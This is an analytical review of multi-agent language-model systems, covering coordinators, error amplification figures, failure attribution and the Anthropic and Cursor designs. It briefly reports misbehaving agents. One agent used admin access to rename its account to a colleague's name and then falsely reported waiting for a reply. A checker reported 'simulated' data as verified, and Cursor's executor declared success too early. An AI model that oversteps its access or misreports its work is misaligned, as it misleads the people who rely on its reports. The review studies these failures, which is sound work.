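Kim and colleagues say their most reliable finding is that adding agents helps little, or does harm, once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. A single agent exceeded that rate on the office, software and planning tests, and adding a coordinator didn't improve results on any of them. But a lower rate didn't guarantee a gain, since the coordinator also worsened results on the terminal tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time.

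Some individual models fit the pattern well. GPT-5 nano, a small model, fixed 5% of the software faults alone and 35% with a coordinator, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 70% to 50%. With only 20 tasks per model, these examples are suggestive at best.

The statistical support is also weaker than the paper claims. After accounting for similarity among results from the same test, the revision cites a p-value of 0.004 as confirmation of the 45% effect. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) But that p-value is for the single agent's success rate as a general predictor, and it mainly shows that teams do well on tasks that single agents also do well on. The term for shrinking returns from extra agents has a p-value of 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05.

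Three newer models give a different picture of web browsing, where the average gain from a coordinator had been almost zero:

- GPT-5.2 rose from 45% alone to 48% with a coordinator, the same as with debating peers.
- Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 44%, but reached 50% with peers.
- Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 34% to 48%, and reached only 40% with peers.

A designer therefore can't assume that a result for one generation of language models will hold for the next. Kim and colleagues built a statistical model that correctly predicted the best design in 87% of the cases they had set aside for testing. For these three newer language models, it predicted the hybrid design every time, but the hybrid was never the best.

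### The figures of 17.2 and 4.4

In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog, Kim and Liu (2026) reported the study's best-known result, which is that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while a coordinator limited the amplification to a factor of 4.4. They described the coordinator as a "validation bottleneck" that catches mistakes before they spread, and put the finding under the heading "Architecture as a safety feature".

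The single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even a team that failed every task would have less than twice as many failures. A team without a coordinator therefore can't get 17 times as many tasks wrong, though a reader could easily conclude that it does.

The revised paper separates two measures that share the name "error amplification". The task-level measure is the one that most people would expect:

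error amplification = the team's failure rate / the single agent's failure rate

A ratio above 1 means that the team fails more often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, but the average success rates in their table give 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for a team with a coordinator and 0.98 for debating peers. The ratio varies widely between tasks. For the team with a coordinator, it is 0.57 in finance and 1.66 in planning.

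The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the second measure, which Kim and colleagues derived from execution records, the logs of what each agent wrote and did. It estimates how much extra computing a system does because its agents fail to coordinate. It doesn't count wrong answers, so it can't be used to predict how many wrong reports a team will deliver.

The comparison with the independent design also overstates the coordinator's advantage, because that design has no way to catch an error. It puts every worker's output into the result without comparing them. Even a simple vote on fixed options discards some wrong answers. The decentralised team is a fairer comparison, because its members check one another. Its figure is 7.8, which reduces the coordinator's advantage from a factor of 3.9 to 1.8. The decentralised team also solved slightly more tasks overall, 47.7% against 46.3%, so the coordinator's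 lower figure didn't mean better final results.

The revision casts further doubt on the measure's importance. In the first version, amplification appeared to reduce performance more on tasks that require many tools. That relationship disappeared when the revision increased the number of tests from four to six. Kim and colleagues now write that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between designs better than the spread of errors does. The amplification figures are the same in both versions, despite the added tests.

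*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment that studies the spread of errors more directly, by putting a known error into the first agent's instructions and tracking the share of agents that have adopted it after each message. In teams where each agent passes its work to the next, the share rises step by step. This measure can't exceed 100%, and a given value means the same thing in every design.

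### Which errors a coordinator catches

The study's breakdown of errors by type is better evidence that coordinators do useful checking. Kim and colleagues looked for four kinds of error in the agents' work:

| Kind of error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
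| Numerical errors that build up | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Misunderstandings or conflicts between agents | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The coordinator's team did best on omissions and contradictions, which are easier to notice when one agent can see all the workers' results. In the heat-pump report, for example, the coordinator could notice that one chapter ignores a finding from another. The coordinator did no better than debating peers on numerical errors. The hybrid team had misunderstandings or conflicts in 12.4% of cases, far more than any other design, probably because its agents had to reconcile the coordinator's instructions with messages from one another.

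### When the coordinator is weaker than its workers

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on the web-browsing test. This small experiment shows how far a team depends on the model at its centre:

| Coordinator | Workers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 34% |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 19% |

Replacing only the coordinator with a weaker model lowered performance by 13 points. Performance also fell with Gemini models, from 37% for a team made up entirely of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents to 23% when the older Gemini 2.0 Flash was the coordinator.

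In both cases, weak workers lowered performance slightly more than a weak coordinator did. A designer who can afford only some strong agents might therefore do better to use them as workers rather than as the coordinator. The results for Claude also suggest this, but the paper gives two different success rates for the all-strong Claude team, 32% and 43%, so it is unclear whether the weaker coordinator helped or made no difference.

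Debating teams with weak members showed no sign of the large drop in score that a weak coordinator caused. Three GPT-5 agents scored 50%, compared with 56% when GPT-5 nano replaced one of them and 51% when it replaced two. Differences of a few points on 100 tasks could easily be chance.

### A simple model of a coordinator that also makes mistakes

A coordinator can remove errors and introduce new ones. The following model, which builds on a formula from Banu, shows how these effects combine. Its numbers are illustrative, not measurements of a real system.

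Suppose five workers each do one part of a job, and each has a 10% chance of making an error. If the errors are independent, all five parts are correct with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. So without any checking, 41% of jobs contain at least one error.

If a coordinator catches and corrects 75% of the workers' errors, the chance that a given worker makes an error that gets through falls from 10% to 2.5%. The chance that all five parts are correct is then 0.975⁵, or 88%, so the failure rate drops from 41% to 12%.

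But suppose the coordinator also spoils 10% of the results, for example by misreading a correct finding when it writes the final report. The job then succeeds only if no worker's error gets through and the coordinator doesn't spoil the result. The probability of that is 0.88 × 0.9, or 79%, so the failure rate is 21%. If the coordinator spoils about 33% of results, the failure rate returns to 41% and the coordinator no longer helps.

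In general, for *n* workers with error rate *p*, a coordinator that catches a share *d* of their errors and spoils a share *s* of results gives a failure rate of

1 − (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*

With five workers and a 10% error rate, different coordinators would produce these results:

| Share of workers' errors caught | Failure rate if the coordinator spoils nothing | Failure rate if it spoils 10% of results | Share spoiled at which the benefit is gone |
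|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 39% | 13% |
| 50% | 23% | 30% | 24% |
| 75% | 12% | 21% | 33% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 41% |

The fewer of the workers' errors a checker catches, the fewer errors it can introduce before it becomes useless. For example, a checker that catches only a quarter of the workers' errors is useless if it spoils one result in eight. However well it checks, the failure rate can't fall below the share of results it spoils.

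The model can't explain the figure of 17.2. Banu defines amplification as the failure rate of the whole job divided by the error rate of one worker, which is 4.1 for five unchecked workers in this example. This ratio can never exceed the number of workers, and the Google teams usually had three, so Banu warns against treating 17.2 and 4.4 as estimates of the formula's terms. Teamwork doesn't cause this kind of amplification. A single agent that did all five parts, with a 10% chance of error in each, would also fail 41% of the time.

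The assumption of independent errors probably makes the coordinator look more effective than it is. If it shares its workers' misconceptions, it is probably least likely to catch an error when several workers make the same one. Stronger models may not solve this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reach almost complete agreement and correct very few errors, while small models stay more independent. It suggests that stronger models write more persuasive justifications, which makes other agents more likely to defer to them. A coordinator could also defer to a persuasive worker.

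Success rates alone don't show how often a coordinator catches errors and how often it makes them. In the model, a coordinator that catches 75% of errors and spoils 33% of results has the same failure rate as one that catches nothing and spoils nothing. An engineer would have to read the records of individual failures to know whether to improve the coordinator's final step, as in the first case, or give it better ways to check its workers, as in the second.

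## Failure records that trace errors to the coordinator

Several studies have examined the records of failed runs by Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent team that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024.

### How Magentic-One's coordinator works

Magentic-One's coordinator directs four workers. WebSurfer browses the internet, FileSurfer opens local files, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them. The coordinator starts by writing down what it knows about the task and drafting a plan in notes called ledgers, which it also uses to track progress. After each worker's result, it checks progress, including whether the team is repeating itself, then picks the next worker, revises the plan or stops.

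The ledgers let the coordinator keep track of a task over dozens of steps, but once a wrong assumption is recorded in their facts or plan, every later instruction may build on it.

### Two failures, step by step

*InconLens* describes a developer's analysis of five Magentic-One runs, none of which finished the same task of rebalancing an investment portfolio. The agents had to read the current holdings and available cash from two local files, look up three share prices and an exchange rate, and then write and run a program that listed what to buy and sell.

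In some runs, FileSurfer couldn't find the right files. Other runs found them but stalled on the share prices. The coordinator kept sending WebSurfer to the same websites until they showed a reCAPTCHA, a test that keeps automated visitors out. WebSurfer couldn't pass the test, and the system couldn't recognise that it needed a person's help. No error message appeared, so the coordinator continued as if another visit might work.

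In the more successful runs, the coordinator gave up on browsing and had Coder write a script to fetch the data. The stuck teams had the same workers, so the developer blamed the coordinator for not changing strategy in time. This is one person's reading of one task, and she had helped design the diagnostic tool.

The portfolio runs stalled without an answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces a different failure from the first mistake to the end. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague.

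From then on, the agent assumed it had asked Alex. It reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, and the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed. Two observations along the way had shown the mistake, but the agent didn't use them. This agent had no coordinator, so a false belief can persist without central control. In a team, though, the coordinator's progress checks are supposed to catch such errors.

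### Why noticing a problem didn't fix it

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to read the full records of 95 failed runs. For each run, Claude identified the earliest error that led to the failure, any later evidence against it, and any response. Of these runs, 29 came from Magentic-One and 59 from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of expert agents for each task:

| | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
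|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 90% | 64% |
| An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |
| The first error was an invented fact or result | 7% | 39% |
| The first error occurred while the task was being set up | 0% | 20% |
| Median number of steps from first error to failure | 18 | 5 |
| The final answer came from the surrounding program | 55% | 0% |

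CaptainAgent's set-up errors are a clear case of failure by the coordinator. In most of them, the manager gave its group a garbled task description or a different one, so the experts never saw the real question. Magentic-One's coordinator didn't make this mistake in the sample, but its errors lasted much longer before the run failed.

Across all the systems, 68 runs contained contradicting evidence, but an agent acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but reported the gyms as verified.

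Magentic-One flagged problems more often than CaptainAgent because its coordinator's ledger records loops. But a coordinator can detect a loop without identifying its cause. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in a different form. In the portfolio task, an equivalent response would be to try a second price website while still assuming that WebSurfer could access it. Agents responded to a problem in 34 of the 95 runs. Four of these responses corrected part of the error, and none corrected all of it.

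Restoring the agents to their state just before the first error wouldn't have solved most of these problems either. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored system would have repeated it.

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they planted faults in a chain of arithmetic steps. A single Claude agent, not a real team, did all the steps. When a tool failed, the agent did the sum by hand and always recovered. It never recovered when its context contained a false value, when earlier results conflicted, or when it acted too soon, and retrying only repeated those errors.

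In a further test, Chen and colleagues asked the agent to look for anomalies and correct them. It recovered from 67% of the hidden faults when they gave it the correct value from the previous step, but from only 8% when they didn't. An instruction to check was not enough without something reliable to check against. A coordinator that reviews its own ledger has the same difficulty, because the ledger contains the false belief.

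The coordinator could store a source with every fact, or recheck the website or file before relying on that fact. Claude judged that an independent agent reading the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, and that rechecking beliefs against the outside world could have caught it in 43%. These estimates come from reading the records, and nobody reran the tasks with the extra checks. Wang and colleagues also didn't have people repeat Claude's annotations, so they couldn't measure how closely human readers would agree with Claude.

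### Final answers that no agent wrote

In 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs, the coordinator crashed after it asked its language model to update the progress ledger and the model provider's content filter rejected the request. The harness, the program that runs the agents, then printed a final answer that neither the coordinator nor a worker had produced.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this with a text search of all 58 Magentic-One runs in the dataset. The crash occurred in 26 runs, and 25 (43%) ended with an answer from the harness. The smaller sample's figure of 55% therefore overstates how common the problem was. The text search is the most reliable result in the study because it doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

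The crash shows that the coordinator was a single point of failure, but not how well it made decisions. The crash may also explain some of the missing repairs, if the coordinator had noticed a problem before the filter stopped it. If the harness had reported the crash, the user would at least have known that there was no real answer.

### How much the coordinator has to keep track of

The coordinator has to absorb the results of every job, while each worker needs to understand only its own. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than twenty language models as coordinators. Each model directed seven workers on tasks with known intermediate answers, called checkpoints. The study measured step success, the share of checkpoints the team got right, and counted a task as a success only if every checkpoint was right.

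Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest step success as coordinator, at 61%. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most whole tasks, at 44%. Some models' accuracy fell early. DeepSeek-V3.1 dropped from 92% at the first step to 22% at the second, while Claude was still 40% to 55% accurate at the third and fourth.

To limit how much the coordinator has to read, Zhu and colleagues gave it a task board. After each job, the coordinator reviews the worker's output and writes a short summary, and it sees only that summary when it plans the next step. In one example, the team had to calculate Europe's share of a company's wholesale distribution. The coordinator condensed a spreadsheet and a report into two numbers, 4,928 for Europe and 12,226 in total, and a worker used them to correctly calculate 40.31%. This saved a lot of space, but if the coordinator had copied the wrong total, nothing on the board would have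 shown the error.

The coordinator also had instructions to treat intermediate files and data as true and not to create verification tasks without a clear sign of error. This prevents wasted steps, but a false result that looks normal shows no such sign, so the instructions discourage checking it.

More reasoning didn't help GPT-5 coordinate. Its step success was 0.251 at high reasoning effort and 0.302 at low effort, which used about 69% fewer tokens. Qwen3-Max also did better with reasoning switched off, reaching 0.413. Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning takes up so much of a model's context that the model attends less to its instructions and the workers' results.

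That is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure attention. A coordinator that thinks longer might also try to verify more, contrary to its instructions, and run out of steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers and had the highest task success, so reasoning models don't always coordinate badly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not show the same effect.

### Testing the entropy model

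Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for how a coordinator's uncertainty changes during a run. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of its choice of worker. Entropy is zero if one worker is certain to be chosen, and highest if all are equally likely. With seven workers, the maximum is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. The formula for entropy at step *t* is

*H*(*t*) = *A* × e^(−*γt*) × sin(*ωt* + *φ*) + *β* × ln(*t* + 1) + *H*₀

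The first term is a decaying wave that represents the coordinator switching between ideas until it settles on a solution. The second term grows slowly as results accumulate in the context. *H*₀ is the baseline uncertainty that the model always has.

The formula has six adjustable parameters (*A*, *γ*, *ω*, *φ*, *β* and *H*₀), and the main analysis covers six steps. A flexible curve with six parameters can pass close to almost any six points, so a good fit is weak evidence for the formula. The paper reports p-values below 0.005, but these don't show that the formula fits the data better than another curve would.

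Beyond the sixth step, the formula can give impossible results because its second term grows without limit, while entropy has a maximum. For DeepSeek-V3.1, *β* is 1.372, so the second term alone reaches 2.85 bits at step seven, above the maximum of 2.81. The wave has practically vanished by then, so only a negative baseline could bring the total back into range, but the baseline represents permanent uncertainty, which can't be negative.

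Zhu and colleagues fit the formula to longer runs of twelve steps, but they estimated new parameters. A stronger test would fit the first six steps and predict the next six. In these longer runs, entropy and step success had a correlation of −0.73. But entropy tends to rise and success tends to fall as a run goes on, so anything else that grows with time would show a similar correlation with success.

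Rising entropy may not mean that coordinators are confused. Across all models and tasks, they chose the same worker 67.7% of the time at the first step, while the most popular worker at the sixth step received 21.6% of the jobs. By the sixth step, one task may need a calculation and another a file search, so the choices would spread out even if every coordinator were certain. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of overload than the entropy formula.

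### Tasks sent to the wrong place

A coordinator can also cause a failure that nobody notices by giving a job to the wrong worker. Suppose the heat-pump team's coordinator sends the energy data to the worker that summarises studies instead of the one that writes code. The summariser may return a fluent paragraph with believable figures, and the coordinator may put it straight into the report. Chen and colleagues write that misrouting often goes unnoticed, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

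They did test how well different methods choose a route. Each of 26 tasks had one correct route, which was to call a tool, run code, split the task up, or answer by reasoning alone. In 16 tasks, simple labels pointed to the right route. In the other ten, the labels were missing or misleading, though the description made the right choice clear:

| Routing method | Helpful labels | Missing or misleading labels |
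|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules based on keywords and labels | 100% | 0% |
| Simple program that compares words in the description | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

The word-comparison program handled every misleading case without using a language model. So a router needs to read the task description but may not need much intelligence to choose correctly. Chen and colleagues designed the ten difficult cases to defeat keyword rules and wrote the correct answers themselves, so the rules' 0% score doesn't show how they perform in ordinary use.

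Coordinators can lose correct answers even when they send the work to the right agents. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, in which at least one agent was right on 95.5% of questions but the coordinated system was right on only 87.4%. A better final decision could recover at most those eight points, because nobody in the system knows in advance which agent is right.

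### How reliable failure attribution is

Failure attribution means finding which agent caused a system to fail and at which step. Engineers need it to decide what to repair, though it doesn't settle who is legally responsible. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a classification of failures that is a common starting point. According to Chen and colleagues, MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups and draws on more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks. Examples include repeating steps, drifting away from the task, stopping too early and checking work incorrectly. Agreement between annotators was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

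MAST identifies symptoms consistently, but you can't tell the cause from the symptom alone. Wang and colleagues found "incorrect verification" in 44 runs. The original error was a bad decision in 16, an invented fact in 16, a garbled handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. Blaming the checker in all 44 would leave the original errors uncorrected.

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether an automated method can identify the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. It contains 184 failed runs, including the Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs that Claude analysed. People labelled each run with the agent at fault and the step whose correction would have avoided the failure.

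Those labels are open to dispute. In 88 of these runs, the earliest error Claude identified matched the human label in 40 cases, came before it in 37 and after it in 11. Where Claude chose an earlier step, the plan or fact sheet usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the labelled step acted on it. On the long Magentic-One runs, Claude's choice was within one step of the human label only 45% of the time. Some disagreement is expected because the earliest error and the decisive step are different things, but the choice between them can shift the blame from a worker to the coordinator that wrote the plan.

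The 25 Magentic-One runs that ended with an answer from the harness are harder to defend as a test. The labels attribute the failure to the coordinator in four of them and to another agent, usually WebSurfer, in 21. WebSurfer may well have made a mistake earlier in the run, but an automated method is scored as correct for naming it and gets no credit for detecting that the coordinator had crashed and no agent had written the final answer.

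Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failure themselves. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, switched off one agent's function in a team and tested whether their method, REPA, could find it. The difficulty is that an agent may perform badly only because it received bad input. REPA therefore subtracts the decline that an agent probably inherited:

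unexplained decline = the agent's decline − the sum of (*w* × the decline of each agent that supplied its input)

The weight *w* estimates how much of a supplier's decline normally passes to the next agent, and a negative unexplained decline counts as zero. If the quality of the search agent's work falls by 0.6 and the summariser's by 0.5, with a weight of 0.8 between them, the summariser's unexplained decline is 0.5 − (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.02. The method therefore attributes the failure to the search agent.

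REPA located the fault 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that looked only at each agent's own change. False alarms fell from 23% to 5%. This is easier than explaining a natural failure, because there was one planted fault and a healthy run for comparison.

### Do coordinators get too much of the blame?

The most direct evidence against coordinators comes from Appendix A of the paper by Zhu and colleagues. They built four agent systems, for research reports, coding, web browsing and document search, each with GPT-4o as the coordinator. The coding system was modelled on Magentic-One. People read the failures and attributed planning and routing errors to the coordinator and tool-use errors to the workers.

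On average, coordinators were responsible for 67.7% of failures and workers for 32.3% (32.4% in the paper's introduction). The coordinators' share was highest in document search, at 79.0%, where coordinators often failed to reconcile conflicting reports from workers. It was lowest in web browsing, at 63.8%, where workers ran into broken image links and unexpected pages. The appendix doesn't give the number of failures or say how often annotators agreed.

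A larger share of the blame doesn't prove that coordinators are less reliable. In the paper's example, the coordinator makes a plan before each round and reviews the results afterwards. If it makes two decisions for every worker action and both kinds of agent are equally error-prone, it will cause two thirds of the errors, which is almost exactly the measured share.

More generally, suppose a coordinator makes *m* decisions for each worker action, and each failure has one cause. The coordinator's error rate per decision, relative to a worker's error rate per action, is then

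(0.677 / 0.323) / *m*

At one decision per action, the coordinator would be 2.1 times as error-prone as a worker. At two, the ratio would be 1.05, and at three it would be 0.70, making the coordinator more reliable than its workers. The study doesn't report the number of decisions per action, so the actual ratio is unknown.

Errors traced to the coordinator may also have begun elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that when a worker fails, the coordinator often rearranges the remaining jobs, which gives it more to reason about and more chances to make mistakes. In a separate test, they replaced the workers' outputs with correct evidence, and the fitted swings in the coordinator's uncertainty shrank from 3.16 to 0.49. The entropy formula is too weak to support a precise conclusion, but the drop suggests that bad worker results cause much of the coordinator's difficulty.

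One error by a coordinator can do more damage than one by a worker. Yu and colleagues planted factual errors in teams built on three language models. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input received the same error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. A coordinator that copies a false fact from its ledger into every worker's instructions could cause the larger loss, although the experiment didn't test that directly.

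The best way to check an attribution is to repair the suspected agent and run the task again. Yu and colleagues did this after disabling agents in six kinds of team. For each attribution method, they restored the original instructions of at most one agent. Restoring the agent that REPA selected raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, nearly the 32% of a team with no disabled agents. It also worked better than restoring a random agent or the one whose work had changed most. For a natural failure in Magentic-One, the equivalent test would be to correct the false entry in the coordinator's ledger, leave the workers unchanged, and see whether the team finishes the task.

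## Lead agents in Anthropic's research system and Cursor's coding system

Anthropic, Cursor and Moonshot have built systems in which one agent may have to direct dozens of workers, compared with four in Magentic-One. All three companies have published accounts of what went wrong. The results below are self-reported unless an outside test is named, and some come from tests the companies keep private.

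### How Anthropic's lead agent works

Anthropic's Research feature answers complicated questions by having several copies of its Claude model search the web and the user's documents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the process:

1. The lead agent analyses the question, chooses an approach and saves its plan to a separate memory. It needs the saved copy because its context window, the text a model can take in at once, holds 200,000 tokens, and the system cuts off anything beyond that.
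2. It starts workers, typically three to five at a time, and gives each one part of the question.
3. The workers search independently, judge what they find and return their findings.
4. The lead agent waits until every worker in the batch has finished.
5. It combines the findings and decides whether to stop or start another batch.
6. A citation agent then matches the report's claims to their sources.

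The lead agent therefore has the final say on the plan, the content and when to stop.

The early mistakes of Anthropic's lead agent were mostly in dividing the work. It once gave workers an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Early versions also started 50 workers for simple questions. Anthropic responded with written rules for the lead agent, which now gives each worker an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Under the rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent, a comparison takes two to four, and complex research may take more than ten.

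### Waiting for the slowest worker

Anthropic says that waiting for each batch of workers to finish creates a bottleneck. The lead agent can't steer workers while they run, the workers can't coordinate with one another, and a single slow search can hold up the whole system. If one worker on the heat-pump report found out right away that the main field study had been withdrawn, the others might keep analysing it until the batch ended.

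The risk grows with the size of the batch. If each worker has a 5% chance of getting stuck, the chance that at least one gets stuck is 23% with five workers and 87% with forty.

Even with the waiting, Anthropic reports that running workers in parallel and letting each use several tools at once cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions, compared with running searches one at a time. Anthropic kept the lead agent waiting for its workers because this makes coordination simpler. If workers reported at different times, the lead agent would have to combine results that might already be out of date.

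### What the extra tokens buy

According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. The multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, which is close to the ratio of turns in Google's controlled comparison.

A team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. The 90.2% is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the two scores. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one by one and failed.

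Much of the gain may come from using more tokens rather than from good leadership. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. A fairer test of the lead agent would compare the multi-agent system with a single agent given the same number of tokens.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

The advantage of a team looks much smaller in a later result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report released with the model in February 2026, gives corrected BrowseComp scores of 83.73% for a single agent and 86.57% for a multi-agent system. This gain and the earlier 90.2% figure aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and tests. But a team has little room to improve on a single agent that already finds most of the answers.

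Anthropic has also released ways for developers to avoid the waiting. Its coding guide *Async Multi-Agent Orchestration with Claude* demonstrates the two designs the company used to test Claude Opus 4.8, one with a fixed-size team and one with workers that run in the background. Every agent has an inbox. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, members of an agent team can message each other directly and share a task list. However, they all edit the same copy of the project, so the documentation advises giving each member different files. These developer tools don't show whether the Research feature itself has stopped waiting for each batch.

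Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* advises that a single agent is enough for most business workflows, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* recommends starting with the simplest design that could work. But in November 2026, Anthropic announced that 1,000 agents with a shared database had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in an experiment. A formal proof suits a team of this size unusually well because a program can check every step, so no coordinator has to judge whether a worker's result is right.

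### How Cursor tried equal agents first

Cursor makes software for programming with AI. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes the company's attempts to have hundreds of agents write a web browser from scratch. Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases* (early 2026), adds several failed designs that the first post left out.

The first team had no leader. Agents of equal rank read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. Only the agent holding a lock could change the file, so that two agents wouldn't claim the same task. But agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three according to the first account, and one to three according to the second.

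Cursor then replaced the lock with a rule that rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the delays, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts of the browser. No agent took responsibility for making a whole feature work.

Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. A planner set out the work, an executor made sure it got done, workers did the individual tasks, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. This solved many of the coordination problems. But each cycle took as long as its slowest worker, and because the planner wrote the plan in advance, the system couldn't adapt when workers discovered something new.

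To make the system more flexible, Cursor merged the planner into the executor and removed the judge. The executor now had to plan, explore the code, assign tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the job was finished. It began to pause at random, do the work itself, start only a few narrow tasks and declare success too early. Lin concluded that the executor had too many jobs at once.

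### Why Cursor settled on layers of planners

In the design that Cursor kept, a root planner is responsible for the entire project but writes no code. If part of the project is large enough, the root planner hands it to a subplanner, which can create subplanners of its own. Each worker edits its own copy of the code. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a report that includes any concerns or departures from the plan. The planner receives each report as a new message, so it doesn't have to wait for a batch of reports.

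Cursor also removed an agent called the integrator, which had checked and merged every worker's changes. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, and Lin found that they could resolve most conflicts themselves.

This history supports hierarchy because work on the difficult parts stalled until particular agents were responsible for them. It also counts against making one agent a bottleneck, since the overloaded executor and the integrator each slowed the system, and it improved when Cursor spread their jobs over many agents. The root planner still sets the overall direction but doesn't approve every change.

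Cursor's comparison wasn't a controlled experiment. Cursor was changing its instructions throughout, and the leaderless team's worst problem came from a particular locking method. The design with a shared datastore and no coordinator kept improving up to 128 agents, which suggests that equals can work together if they don't all have to wait for the same file.

Removing the central check also had a drawback. When Cursor required every change to be error-free, one small mistake could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Cursor therefore accepted a small, steady rate of errors, and Lin suggests a final clean-up before release. The agents reached about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour, far more than people could review. Lin later admitted that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

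### How much a coordinator of 40 workers has to read

If a coordinator has 40 workers and each returns a report of 2,000 tokens, or about three pages, the coordinator has to read 80,000 tokens per round. A context window of 200,000 tokens has room for only two rounds.

A larger context window would only delay the problem. Osmani points out in *Claude Code Swarms* that models perform worse as their context fills up, even well before the limit, because it becomes harder to focus on what matters.

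Short summaries and layers of sub-coordinators both reduce the load:

| Arrangement | Tokens the top coordinator reads per round | Most tokens any one coordinator reads per round |
|---|---|---|
| 40 full reports go to one coordinator | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 40 workers each send a 200-token summary | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Five sub-coordinators each read eight full reports and send a 1,000-token summary | 5,000 | 16,000 |

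With layers, the five sub-coordinators can read at the same time, and no coordinator has to read more than 16,000 tokens. The total amount of reading doesn't fall, because the sub-coordinators still read 80,000 tokens between them and the top coordinator reads another 5,000.

Simon Willison, a software developer, interviewed Lin and published a screenshot of Cursor's browser project that shows nine planners and 111 tasks in progress, or about 12 tasks per planner. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes a smaller version in which the top coordinator talks to only two "feature leads". Each lead directs two or three specialists, whose work the top coordinator never sees in detail.

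### What summaries leave out

Every summary in the table omits at least 90% of the original text. Most of the omitted text is unnecessary, but whoever writes the summary has to guess what the coordinator will need.

Details that matter only in combination are especially easy to lose. Suppose one heat-pump worker learns that the best field study covered only well-insulated houses, and a worker under a different sub-coordinator learns that the housing association's homes are draughty. Together, these facts mean that the study may not apply to those homes. But neither fact looks important in its own branch, and only the top coordinator can notice the connection.

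If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, and each fact passes through one summary, both facts reach the top 81% of the time. The chance falls to 66% with two summaries on each path and to 53% with three. The 90% figure is only an illustration, but the loss grows with every layer.

Anthropic compares this to a "game of telephone", in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. To prevent it, workers save their full results as files and send the lead agent only a short reference, so that code, tables and long reports aren't rewritten along the way. But the lead agent still has to judge which files are worth opening, and it may have only a summary to judge from.

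Cursor's planners have an extra safeguard because they can inspect the shared code. If a report omits an important detail, the program may also fail to run, which exposes the omission, whereas a research report can still read well without that detail.

### When two planners decide the same question

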